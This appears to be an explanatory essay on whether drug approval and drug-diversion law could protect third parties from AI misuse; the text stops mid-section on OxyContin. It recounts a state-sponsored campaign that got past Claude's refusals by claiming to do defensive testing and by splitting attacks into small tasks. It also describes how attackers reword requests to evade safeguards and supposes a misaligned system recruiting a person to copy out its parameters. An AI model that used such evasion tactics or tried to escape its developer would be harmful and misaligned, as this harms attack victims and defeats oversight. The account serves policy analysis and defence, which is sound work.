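# Which existing regimes could protect societies from misuse of AI? Drug approval, arms control, public health and critical infrastructure compared

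## What societal-scale misuse is and who is left unprotected

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to harm others. It can range from one fraudulent email to harm across a whole society. Governments already run several regimes for products and technologies that can do great damage. Each regime is a set of rules, institutions and enforcement powers that governs one kind of risk. Proposals for AI borrow from many of these regimes, including the law on medicines.

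Drug approval mainly protects the person who takes the drug. Before a company can sell a drug, a regulator checks whether it is safe and effective for the patients who will use it. If the drug does harm, the person harmed chose to take it and had a label to read and usually a doctor to ask. Suppose instead that someone uses an AI model to break into the control system of a city's waterworks and shuts off the supply. The model did what its user wanted, but the people without water are third parties who neither bought nor used it. They accepted no terms of service and had no chance to weigh the benefits against the risks. They could learn almost nothing about their own danger from proof that the model is safe and effective for its users.

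*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI by two computer scientists at Berkeley, offers a usable definition of harm of this size. It distinguishes harm to individuals from harm to an entire society, which it calls societal-scale harm, and it also counts harm to individuals or groups as societal-scale once it is sufficiently widespread. It gives no figure for "sufficiently", so the border is vague. An attack on the computers of every hospital in a country would count, but the same attack on one clinic would not on most readings.

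### Misuse, mistakes and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, distinguishes misuse from other dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user is the adversary, such as a hacker who has a model help with attacks on critical infrastructure (systems such as power and water whose failure would endanger a society). In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake involves no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The paper also describes structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, firms and systems, so that changing any one of them would not have prevented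 the harm.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Ordinary safety engineering, especially testing, works well against mistakes but less well against misuse, because an attacker will study the tests and look for a way around them. Shah and colleagues therefore want to give their red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weak points) extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than any tester.

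Their definition of misuse is too narrow for deciding who needs protection, because it covers only harm "against the intent of the developer". If a state trains its own model to track down dissidents, the state is the developer and intends the harm, so the definition excludes this use even though the dissidents still need protection. The broader definition, deliberate use to harm others, covers such cases regardless of who built the system.

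Solving misalignment would not prevent misuse either. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that an AI system that reliably serves human goals also creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. For example, a model that does whatever its user asks will also help a user who wants to cause harm. They think some ways of aligning a model could in principle avoid this tradeoff, but they look to robustness, technical control and "especially good governance" for much of the protection.

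Shah and colleagues point out that real cases can mix the categories. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help copy its parameters out of the laboratory, and defenders would then need measures against both misalignment and misuse.

### Whose act causes the harm

Critch and Russell classify societal-scale harms by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. Their taxonomy is a decision tree of five questions about the people who created the technology.

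1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which the trading algorithms of many firms together took over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, Type 2, "bigger than expected".
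3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, Type 4, willful indifference, where a firm pursues profit or influence and lets the damage happen.
5. Were they primarily state actors? If not, Type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, Type 6, state weaponization.

Misuse falls under Types 5 and 6, though the fit is imperfect. In the tree, intent means the creators' intent, but the discussion of Type 5 is largely about other people repurposing a harmless product, for example by adapting software that flies delivery drones so that it delivers explosives. Read literally, the tree would put that case under one of the unintended types. For a general-purpose model with millions of users, the classification has to consider the user's intent as well as the creator's.

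Critch and Russell look for a technical remedy for criminal weaponization, and their example shows how hard it is to find one. A developer wants to release a program that describes images but doesn't want strangers to use it to study individuals, so the developer adds a check that rejects pictures of people. Anyone who can separate the two parts can run the describing part without the check. Cryptographers are working on ways to scramble a program so that its parts can't be separated, but Critch and Russell concede that the rigorous methods are still too inefficient to be practical. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, have the same weakness today.

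State weaponization is even harder to prevent. Measures that stop criminals may also hold back states without strong AI laboratories of their own. States with such laboratories don't need foreign developers, and for these cases Critch and Russell offer mostly research ideas, such as AI tools that help countries negotiate. They call this "a long shot".

They also write that algorithms will eventually need regulation in the same way as food and drugs. They make this comparison in their discussion of Type 1, using the example of lead in food, a slow poison that eaters cannot detect and that nobody put there out of malice. They do not return to the comparison when they discuss weaponization.

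### From intention to harm

In most cases, a person who wants to do harm with AI goes through six steps before anyone is hurt. Each step is a possible control point, where an authority or a firm can intervene.

| Step | What it involves | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | An account, a stolen key to someone else's account, or a downloaded open-weight model | Developers and cloud firms, which can vet customers and guard a model's parameters; governments, through export licences |
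| Uplift | The model raises the attacker's ability above what it would have been without AI | Developers, through refusal training and programs that detect harmful requests |
| Materials or targets | Ingredients and equipment for a physical weapon, or a computer system with a weak point | Suppliers that screen orders; software makers and system operators that close holes |
| Attack | The attacker acts | Police and intelligence services; the target's own security staff; the developer, if the attack runs through its model |
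| Spread | The damage passes from the first victims to others | Health authorities, network operators, software vendors |
| Recovery | Victims restore what they lost, quickly or slowly | Hospitals, utilities, emergency services, governments |

A developer can do more about the top rows of the table than the bottom ones. Most of the measures Shah and colleagues propose against misuse limit access and uplift: securing the model's parameters, training it to refuse, monitoring, and restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users. They test models for dangerous capabilities to decide whether these measures are needed. One of their proposals, listed under "societal readiness", applies lower in the table. It uses AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers find them, so that even an attacker with a dangerous model achieves little.

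The developer of an open-weight model can do little to prevent misuse after releasing it. Controls at later steps still work whichever model the attacker used, and even if they used none. How much harm any one control prevents depends on the probabilities at every step in the chain, and an attacker blocked at one step may find a way around it.

### The campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025

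*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labels GTG-1002, used the company's model Claude in an operation that combined several of these steps. The group tried to break into the networks of roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

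The human operators chose the targets and built a framework around Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets Claude write and run software by itself. The framework split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that looked legitimate individually. The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. They then delegated to it nearly everything between the choice of target and the final theft. Claude mapped networks, found weak points, wrote the code to exploit them, collected and tested passwords, moved from system to system, copied databases, sorted the contents by intelligence value and wrote up the results.

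Humans intervened at approval points to decide when to move from reconnaissance to active attack, whether to use stolen credentials and what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked on a database for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Anthropic's shorter post on the campaign puts the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per target campaign, and the company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

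That percentage covers the running of the attacks but not the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. Claude's output also included invented results, such as credentials that did not work and "discoveries" that were public information, so the operators had to check it.

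Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, told a U.S. House hearing in December 2025 that, by a preliminary estimate, the model did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. He also said that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The uplift was in speed and in the number of targets one operator could handle.

Graham's testimony gives the fullest account of the detection. Anthropic runs classifiers (programs that score activity for signs of harmful use) and pattern-matching rules like those security firms use to recognise malicious software. One of these systems triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A fairly simple lie had got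 past the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring caught the misuse only after some break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic also found signs that the group had given other teams its access to the breached systems for longer operations, and closing Claude accounts does not remove that access.

Nearly all of this account comes from one company with a product to sell, so it is fair to question how far to believe it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as addresses and file signatures) that other defenders could use to look for the same intruder. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited the company for its disclosure but wrote that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated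 and which standard tools could have done as well. In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender called the claims bold and speculative, and the Chinese embassy in the United States denied involvement. The analyst Jeremy Kirk told Information Age he would like to hear from one of the organisations attacked.

It is also unclear why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was watching. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, speculated to CyberScoop that they wanted to be seen.

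The doubts are more about who did it and how impressive it was than about whether such automation is possible. CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a similar framework built on a public version of ChatGPT. The method has apparently spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports the same operating model in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This finding too rests on Anthropic's own account, though the report names malware families and has a section for indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had separately described the theft method in one of its cases.

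GTG-1002 probably falls short of societal scale by the definition above, because it consisted of a handful of break-ins for espionage. Some of the later cases come closer. In one, criminals broke into a software provider and through it took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Those customers, and the people in their records, had no dealings with the attackers' AI supplier and no say in how well it monitored its accounts. Even good account checks would have left a gap, because members of the same criminal network stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks.

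### Regimes that might protect third parties

Five existing regimes could serve as models. Premarket approval protects patients from unsafe or ineffective drugs by requiring a regulator to accept evidence about a medicine before a company may sell it. Drug-diversion control protects the public, including people who never had a prescription, from lawful drugs and ingredients that end up in unlawful use. States built arms control to protect themselves and their populations from one another's weapons, and to keep the worst of those weapons from spreading to new owners. Public-health governance protects whole populations from disease and other shared hazards, whether or not they are deliberate. Critical-infrastructure governance protects everyone who depends on power, water, hospitals or payments from the failure of those systems, including failures caused by attackers.

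Critics of restricting the models themselves argue that such rules would do more harm than the misuse they prevent, especially to open models and the people who build on them. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied this criticism to the GTG-1002 report. According to The Stack, he accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". He also told a US senator who had taken the report seriously that people who wanted regulatory capture, rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain, were manipulating him.

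## The case for approving AI models before release, as drugs are approved

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Congress made this review compulsory in 1938, a year after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a toxic solvent that its maker had not tested, killed over 100 people. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused deformities in thousands of children in other countries, Congress also began to require substantial evidence that a drug works. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of whether the FDA's methods would suit AI, covers this history and the resulting procedure.

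### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

1. **Laboratory and animal tests.** The company checks whether the compound is poisonous, first in the laboratory and then in animals, before any person takes it.
2. **Permission for human trials.** The company writes a protocol, a plan that fixes whom it will treat, how, and which outcomes it will measure. The FDA reviews the protocol and the animal results. A separate ethics committee, the institutional review board, must also agree.
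3. **Phase 1.** Fewer than 100 people, usually healthy ones, take the drug over several months so that investigators can find a safe dose.
4. **Phase 2.** Up to several hundred people with the disease take it for up to two years. Investigators look for benefits and side effects.
5. **Phase 3.** Up to 3,000 volunteers take part for one to four years, which gives firmer evidence of benefit and a chance to see less common reactions.
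6. **Application.** The company submits its results in a very large dossier. FDA staff examine the data, sometimes inspect the company's records and sites, and may ask a committee of outside experts for advice. They then approve the drug or ask for more evidence.
7. **Label.** The FDA reviews the proposed label as part of the application. It lists the approved uses, the doses and the risks that the trials found.
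8. **Monitoring and withdrawal.** After approval the FDA collects reports of adverse events and can require further trials. It can have the label changed or take the drug off the market.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, defines approval regulation by two powers in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a draft he marked as preliminary. The regulator requires a firm to run experiments on a new product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. Many governments require a form or a fee before a product goes on sale, but the FDA ties its veto to the experiments. Most of the system's cost comes from these experiments rather than from the decision itself.

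### Consent and the burden of proof

Trials on people depend on informed consent. Before the first dose, investigators must explain the trial's purpose, what will happen, the foreseeable risks, the alternatives, and volunteers' right to leave at any time without penalty. Volunteers then agree in writing, with narrow exceptions such as some emergency research. Patients who later buy the drug consent less formally, by choosing to take it.

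Nobody could collect that kind of consent to the risk of AI misuse. The people who would lose their water in an attack on a city's waterworks can't be identified in advance. A regulator that approved a model would have to accept the risk on their behalf, in exchange for benefits that go largely to others. That makes the decision more political than approving a medicine, where the same patient gets most of the benefit and bears most of the risk.

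The burden of proof is easier to copy. A company has to show the FDA that its drug is safe and effective, and if the evidence is thin, the drug stays off the market even if the FDA has not shown that it is dangerous. In an interview in *An FDA for AI?* (Hendrix, 2023), Connor Dunlop, who co-wrote *Safe before sale*, contrasted this with early British practice. Developers had agreed to give the UK's AI Safety Institute early access to their models, but the institute then had to find the risks itself. If nobody investigated a danger, the public bore the risk, whereas under the drug rule the missing evidence would count against the developer.

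### The case for copying it

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" predate ChatGPT. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for Algorithms" in 2017. Stuart Russell, Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg called for drug-style trials of algorithms some years before *TASRA*, which Russell wrote with Critch, made the comparison with food and drugs. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for an FDA-like safety review before widespread deployment. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for an agency that would license the most capable systems and could take the licence away. The Ada Lovelace Institute counted 43 submissions that mentioned the FDA among the responses to a US government agency's request for evidence on AI accountability that year.

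Critch and Russell's example of lead in food gives one reason to have an official examiner. Consumers can't detect the lead themselves, so someone with a laboratory has to test the food before they eat it. The potential victims of a model that can help plan an attack are no better able to examine the model.

Timing is another reason to require approval before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, drawing on interviews with 20 experts, distinguishes the point where a risk arises from the point where it spreads beyond anyone's control. An approval gate works best between the two, when a regulator can identify the risk and still stop it. For general-purpose models, the institute recommends a gate at release, with outside audits as part of the process. The argument is particularly strong for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

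A regulator also has the most power over a company before it starts selling. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of large technology firms, makes this point about both drugs and AI. Technology companies often treat fines as a routine expense. A drug company cannot sell a new drug until it satisfies the FDA, whereas the agency has a much weaker record of regulating drugs already on the market.

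AI Now puts even more weight on the knowledge that an approval process produces. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI developers might likewise learn more about their models if their income depended on it, and the regulator would learn too. *Safe before sale* recommends starting with lighter approval requirements and strict transparency, then setting fixed thresholds once there are agreed standards for testing. The FDA also took decades to build its expertise.

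The two institutes disagree about where in the supply chain approval would work. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants approval to apply to the underlying model, because a flaw there passes to every product that other firms build on it. AI Now thinks the FDA's approach fits finished applications best, because a regulator can test a known use. It considers identifying all of an underlying model's possible harms in advance a "potentially intractable" problem, and it does not endorse a new agency. Approving only applications would leave out much of the danger from misuse, because an attacker can use the general model directly. But a regulator approving the model would face the problem AI Now describes, of identifying its harms in advance.

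Drug approval also favours large companies, because a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars. Dunlop replied to Hendrix that a large AI training run can already cost hundreds of millions, so the market may tend towards a few firms anyway, and that the European drug regulator has an office to help smaller ones. Another worry is that companies will capture the regulator. About half of the FDA's budget of roughly $8 billion comes from company fees, around a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, and McKinsey advised the agency on opioids while drug makers were paying the firm to help sell them. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two opponents of AI licensing whom AI Now quotes, call the idea a recipe for technological stagnation.

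### A gate before training and a gate before deployment

A drug must pass regulatory review before human trials and again before sale. A 2024 blueprint for approving frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, also calls for two reviews, though its details come from the certification of new aircraft types. It would apply only to models whose planned training exceeds a set threshold of computing power, so most developers would never deal with the regulator.

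The developer needs a first approval from the regulator before it can start training. To get it, the developer tells the regulator what it plans to build, how long training will take and how capable it expects the model to become at each stage. It also has to show that agreed safety and security measures are in place. While the regulator monitors training, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.

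At the second gate, before deployment, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator specifies in writing how the developer may deploy it and which safety and security measures must continue afterwards.

The training gate has no close equivalent in *Safe before sale*, which recommends only that developers notify regulators of large training runs. The gate's main advantage for preventing misuse is that it covers theft. A review just before release would come too late if a spy had already stolen the finished model's parameters. Drug companies face espionage too, but someone who steals a formula still has to manufacture the drug, whereas someone who steals a model's parameters needs only the computers to run it.

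The blueprint has considerable weaknesses. It acknowledges that tests cannot yet reliably show whether a model meets the requirements, and that even listing all the requirements may be hard. A developer could use an uncertified model internally, and inspectors would struggle to detect it. The computing threshold may also stop separating dangerous models from harmless ones.

### Hassett's remark and what became of it

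For a few weeks in 2026 the US government seemed ready to try a form of pre-release approval. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old weaknesses in widely used software, and gave access only to a handful of partner companies. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that officials were studying an executive order on such models. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying the models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

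The government had little capacity to approve AI models before release. According to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests models, had carried out 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers. A think tank aligned with President Trump put CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at $30 million. The FDA employs around 18,000 people, though it also regulates food, medical devices and tobacco.

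The White House soon retreated from the comparison. On the evening of Hassett's interview, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was not in the business of "picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg Law, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). Officials then drafted an order that was far from drug approval. According to Görgen's critical commentary, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026), under the leaked draft companies could volunteer to give the government access to certain models for 90 days before launch, and the National Security Agency would run classified evaluations. One clause ruled out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

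Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, and said the order "could have been a blocker". Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, had talked him out of it in a last-minute call. Trump signed a slimmed-down version on 2 June.

Görgen argues that even the abandoned draft should not have been compared to the FDA, because the FDA is a civilian agency whose rules are open to public comment and whose decisions companies can challenge in court. He is right about that, but he overstates the contrast when he adds that the FDA's evaluations are public. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the agency publishes only a summary of the evidence on safety and efficacy. For third parties, the secrecy matters less than the fact that developers had no duty to take part,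 since a developer with a dangerous model could have declined the review.

In July Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". He said that an agency requiring a team of lawyers for every release would put sand in the gears. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), which relays the interview, also cites the newspaper's observation that only weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of Mythos and had held up an OpenAI launch. So the administration was willing to stop a release but did not want a standing procedure with published tests that a developer could prepare for and pass.

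The discussion then moved to other forms of regulation. By late July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, industry and government were close to agreeing on something like FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. According to the Hindustan Times, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator. The drug analogy still has prominent supporters. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, called for FDA-style approval in October 2026. The bills then before Congress differed over who could halt a model.

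### Where the analogy breaks down

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) conclude that approval regulation would be a poor fit for frontier AI if governments applied it "simplistically", but they don't reject it altogether.

The first difficulty in approving AI models as drugs are approved is defining the product. Carpenter's earlier draft explains that drug regulators govern a molecule, which the law defines and which is the same in every pill. A model has no fixed form, because its developer updates it, customers train it further on their own data, and other firms connect it to tools. The GTG-1002 hackers built their own framework around Claude Code, and much of the danger came from the combination. A regulator that had approved the model alone would not have seen that framework. But no regulator could keep up if every combination needed its own approval.

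Another objection is that the odds of harm from frontier AI are unknown. When the FDA reviews a drug, it knows roughly what could go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so toxicologists have standard measurements for liver damage and statistical models of how often it occurs. Carpenter calls the situation with frontier AI Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who separated risks with known odds from uncertainty that cannot be quantified. Nobody knows how often a new model will help someone attack a power grid, and it may not even be possible to list every possible attack. Proof of safety is therefore hard to define, because the developer does not know which harms it has to rule out.

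Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the risks may be transmissible. A bad reaction to a pill affects only the patient who took it, but malicious software written with a model's help can spread from computer to computer, and a method for getting round a model's safeguards can spread from person to person. An approval decision that weighs only the benefits and harms to users would leave out most of the damage.

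Finally, many parties may share responsibility for an AI system. A drug has a sponsor, the company that prepares the dossier and answers to the regulator. With AI, one firm may train the model, another adapt it, a third host it and a fourth sell the application. This objection is weaker for the largest models, which few firms produce, and Carpenter's draft says that approval is more feasible with fewer producers. It is much stronger for open-weight models, whose later developers may be anonymous.

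### Random patients and deliberate attackers

Misuse creates a further problem even when a regulator can define the product and count the failures. Two calculations with made-up numbers illustrate it.

If 3,000 patients, a random sample of the people who will use a drug, take it and none has a serious reaction, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of serious reactions is below about 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that all 3,000 would escape a reaction is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and at any higher rate it is smaller. A rate just below 1 in 1,000 would still mean nearly 1,000 serious reactions if a million people took the drug, which is one reason the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval.

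Suppose a developer tests a model's safeguards with 3,000 harmful requests, a random sample of those it expects, and the safeguards stop every one. By the same arithmetic, the failure rate could still be close to 1 in 1,000. At that rate, attackers who make 693 independent attempts are more likely than not to succeed at least once. With 5,000 attempts, the probability rises to about 99.3 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰).

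| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of at least one failure in 5,000 independent attempts |
|---|---|
| 99% | Practically 100% |
| 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 99.99% | 39% |
| 99.999% | 4.9% |

The developer would need to run about 300,000 random test requests without a failure to establish the last row with the same 95 per cent confidence.

For many drugs, a serious reaction in 1 in 1,000 patients is acceptable if the illness is severe enough, because the other 999 benefit and the harm is limited to one person. But a single failure of a safeguard against mass harm may be enough for an attacker to succeed.

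Real attackers are more dangerous than the calculation suggests because their attempts aren't independent. Unlike patients, who don't search for the dose that will hurt them, attackers search for requests that get past the safeguards. They reword a refused request, split it into innocent-looking parts or pretend to be a security tester, and they keep whatever works. Once they find a method, it may work nearly every time instead of once in 1,000 attempts, and they can sell it or post it online. The average failure rate on typical requests is therefore a poor measure of safety against misuse. A more useful measure would be how much time, skill and money someone needs to find a failure.

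Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. If a developer closes an account after ten suspicious requests, its owner doesn't get 5,000 tries, although they may open another account. With an open-weight model, there is no account to close, and users can remove many of the safeguards. Even after a safeguard fails, a user must take further steps to cause harm.

### What approval could still achieve

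A regulator could use the FDA's two powers without copying its statistics. It could require tests by red teams as well informed as those that Shah and colleagues want, and refuse approval if the red teams succeed on too small a budget. These tests would give the regulator evidence about the kind of person it is worried about, which a random sample of requests cannot provide, but they would not prove that a model is safe.

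Carpenter gives other reasons to keep parts of the system. A regulator usually sets a higher bar than a company would set for itself, so companies run more experiments, and the results can benefit everyone. Drug companies also know that the same agency will judge their future products, which gives even profitable firms a reason to behave well. The same pressure should work on AI developers, perhaps more strongly, since they release new models far more often than drug companies launch drugs. It would not affect a developer that planned to release only one model.

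For harms without known probabilities, he suggests what he calls speculative pathology, in which regulators would imagine in detail how a disaster might happen and treat that work as at least as important as estimating the odds. People tend to assume the worst event on record is the worst possible, and a regulator that tested only for past attacks would make the same mistake. But anyone can imagine a disaster, so without some standard for which scenarios count, a regulator could use the method to block any model it disliked.

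Carpenter and Ezell think the most promising approach is to learn by experiment. Governments could try out individual elements of approval, improving their tests as they go and learning from other kinds of AI regulation. Carpenter adds in his draft that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so a government that tried compulsory testing without the power to block a release, for example, would not be committing itself to a full FDA-style approval system. He expects any workable arrangement to combine approval with other tools, such as legal liability for harm.

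Approval before release assumes that developers will apply for it. Dunlop told Hendrix that such rules depend on some goodwill from companies, and that bad actors will not, for example, label their deepfakes. Hendrix asked whether governments would have to watch for unapproved models, just as society uses other means to police people who make drugs in their basements. Dunlop had no answer to what a regulator should do if a company trained a large model and released it without assessing the risks at all, but he said that nobody had yet seen this happen.

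## How drug law handles diversion and abuse

FDA approval does little to stop people from making drugs illegally or selling lawful pills to buyers without a prescription. In the United States, a separate agency, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), handles these crimes under a separate law, the Controlled Substances Act (CSA) of 1970.

As the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), the act has two overlapping parts. One requires the people and firms that lawfully handle controlled drugs to register with the DEA, keep records and guard against diversion into unlawful use. The other punishes anyone who makes, sells or possesses such drugs outside that system. The act covers heroin and LSD as well as some prescription medicines. The DEA estimates that these medicines make up 10 to 11 per cent of all US prescriptions. Congress wanted patients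 to keep their access to them, so the act tries to stop their diversion without banning them.

Drug researchers often use "misuse" to mean taking a medicine without a prescription or only for the feeling it gives. "Non-medical use" is a clearer term, because most people who do this intend no harm to anyone, unlike the attackers who misuse AI.

### The closed system

The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules according to their medical value, their potential for abuse and the dependence they cause. Schedule I, which includes heroin, has the strictest controls. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add a substance through ordinary rulemaking or, if the danger is imminent, by temporary order. Chemists can sometimes avoid the controls by slightly altering a listed molecule. In February 2018 the DEA responded by putting a whole class of fentanyl variants into Schedule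 I for two years, and Congress extended that temporary order ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The DEA also sets quotas on how much of certain drugs manufacturers may produce. *Drug Control* (2020), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, describes how registration creates a "closed system". A registered manufacturer sells to a registered distributor, which sells to a registered pharmacy, and someone must account for the drug at each stage until a patient receives it. About 1,250 firms report more than 72 million transactions a year to ARCOS, a DEA database.

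Distributors must also monitor their customers' orders. An order is suspicious if it is unusually large or frequent, or if it departs sharply from the normal pattern. The US Code's *Suspicious orders* section (2020) requires every registrant to run a system for spotting such orders and to notify the DEA when it finds one. The DEA's proposed rule, *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020), offered distributors two options, one being to report the order immediately and refuse to fill it.

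State prescription drug monitoring programs record the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, so that a doctor can see whether a patient has already obtained the same drug elsewhere. The programs are aimed at "doctor shopping", in which someone poses as a patient at several practices to collect prescriptions.

The same law also regulates "listed chemicals", which illegal laboratories need to make drugs but which often have lawful uses too. Ephedrine, for example, is both a decongestant and a precursor of methamphetamine. A 1988 United Nations convention commits its parties to monitor international trade in listed precursors. For the most closely watched chemicals, an importing country can ask exporting countries to notify it before a shipment leaves.

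The DEA collected far more information than it used. GAO found that the agency mostly searched its data when field offices asked, although it could have run automated checks for odd patterns, such as a town that bought far more than its neighbours. Pharmacies could also spread their purchases over several distributors, and until February 2018 the DEA gave distributors no tool for seeing how much of a drug a customer had bought from their competitors.

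### OxyContin and the people who never had a prescription

OxyContin did enormous damage even though the FDA had approved it and the CSA governed its distribution. Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller in 1996. Each pill held a large dose of oxycodone, an opioid, and released it over twelve hours, but anyone who crushed the pill got the whole dose at once. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) recount in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that FDA officials at first thought the slow release would make the drug less attractive to abusers. The original label therefore falsely stated that OxyContin had a lower potential for abuse, and Purdue built its marketing on that claim.

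*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) adds that the FDA let Purdue claim that addiction was rare when opioids were used legitimately to treat pain. Purdue's advertising also relied on a "study" that was a letter of about 100 words to a medical journal. Until 2001, the FDA did not require OxyContin's label to acknowledge that nobody had data on the true rate of addiction. By 2003, annual sales of the drug had risen from $44.8 million to $1.5 billion. In 2007, Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading users about the risk and paid about $600 million.

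Much of the harm fell on people other than the patients, including families and communities. The National Academies' *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017) reports that annual overdose deaths from prescription opioids tripled between 1999 and 2011, and that many lawfully dispensed pills reached people they had not been prescribed to. In 2015, HIV and hepatitis C spread in southern Indiana among people who shared needles to inject Opana ER, another approved opioid.

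The FDA had commissioned the National Academies' study to help it rethink how it weighs the risks and benefits of opioids. The committee found that the agency traditionally looks at one product at a time and relies on the manufacturer's data. It called this approach adequate for most drugs but not for opioids. It recommended that the FDA explicitly consider an opioid's effects on the patient's household and on the community, including crime and unemployment, as well as diversion and the risk that users will move on to heroin. Clinical trials can't measure most of this, so the committee suggested adding evidence from sources such as online forums, relatives and other third parties.

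The FDA was already moving in this direction. According to an article on Medical Xpress (2017), the maker of Opana ER had withdrawn the drug at the agency's request a week before the study appeared. In 2019 the FDA published draft guidance on opioid painkillers under which it considers misuse and overdose among people other than the patient. The guidance doesn't bind the agency, and it came more than twenty years after OxyContin went on sale. Still, it partly answers Carpenter and Ezell's worry about approval decisions that leave out harm to others, because it shows that a regulator can count that harm if it chooses to.

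### The crush-resistant pill

In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin and replaced it with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. The price stayed the same, and patients who swallowed the pill whole noticed little difference. The change is useful to researchers because it happened across the whole country in a single month.

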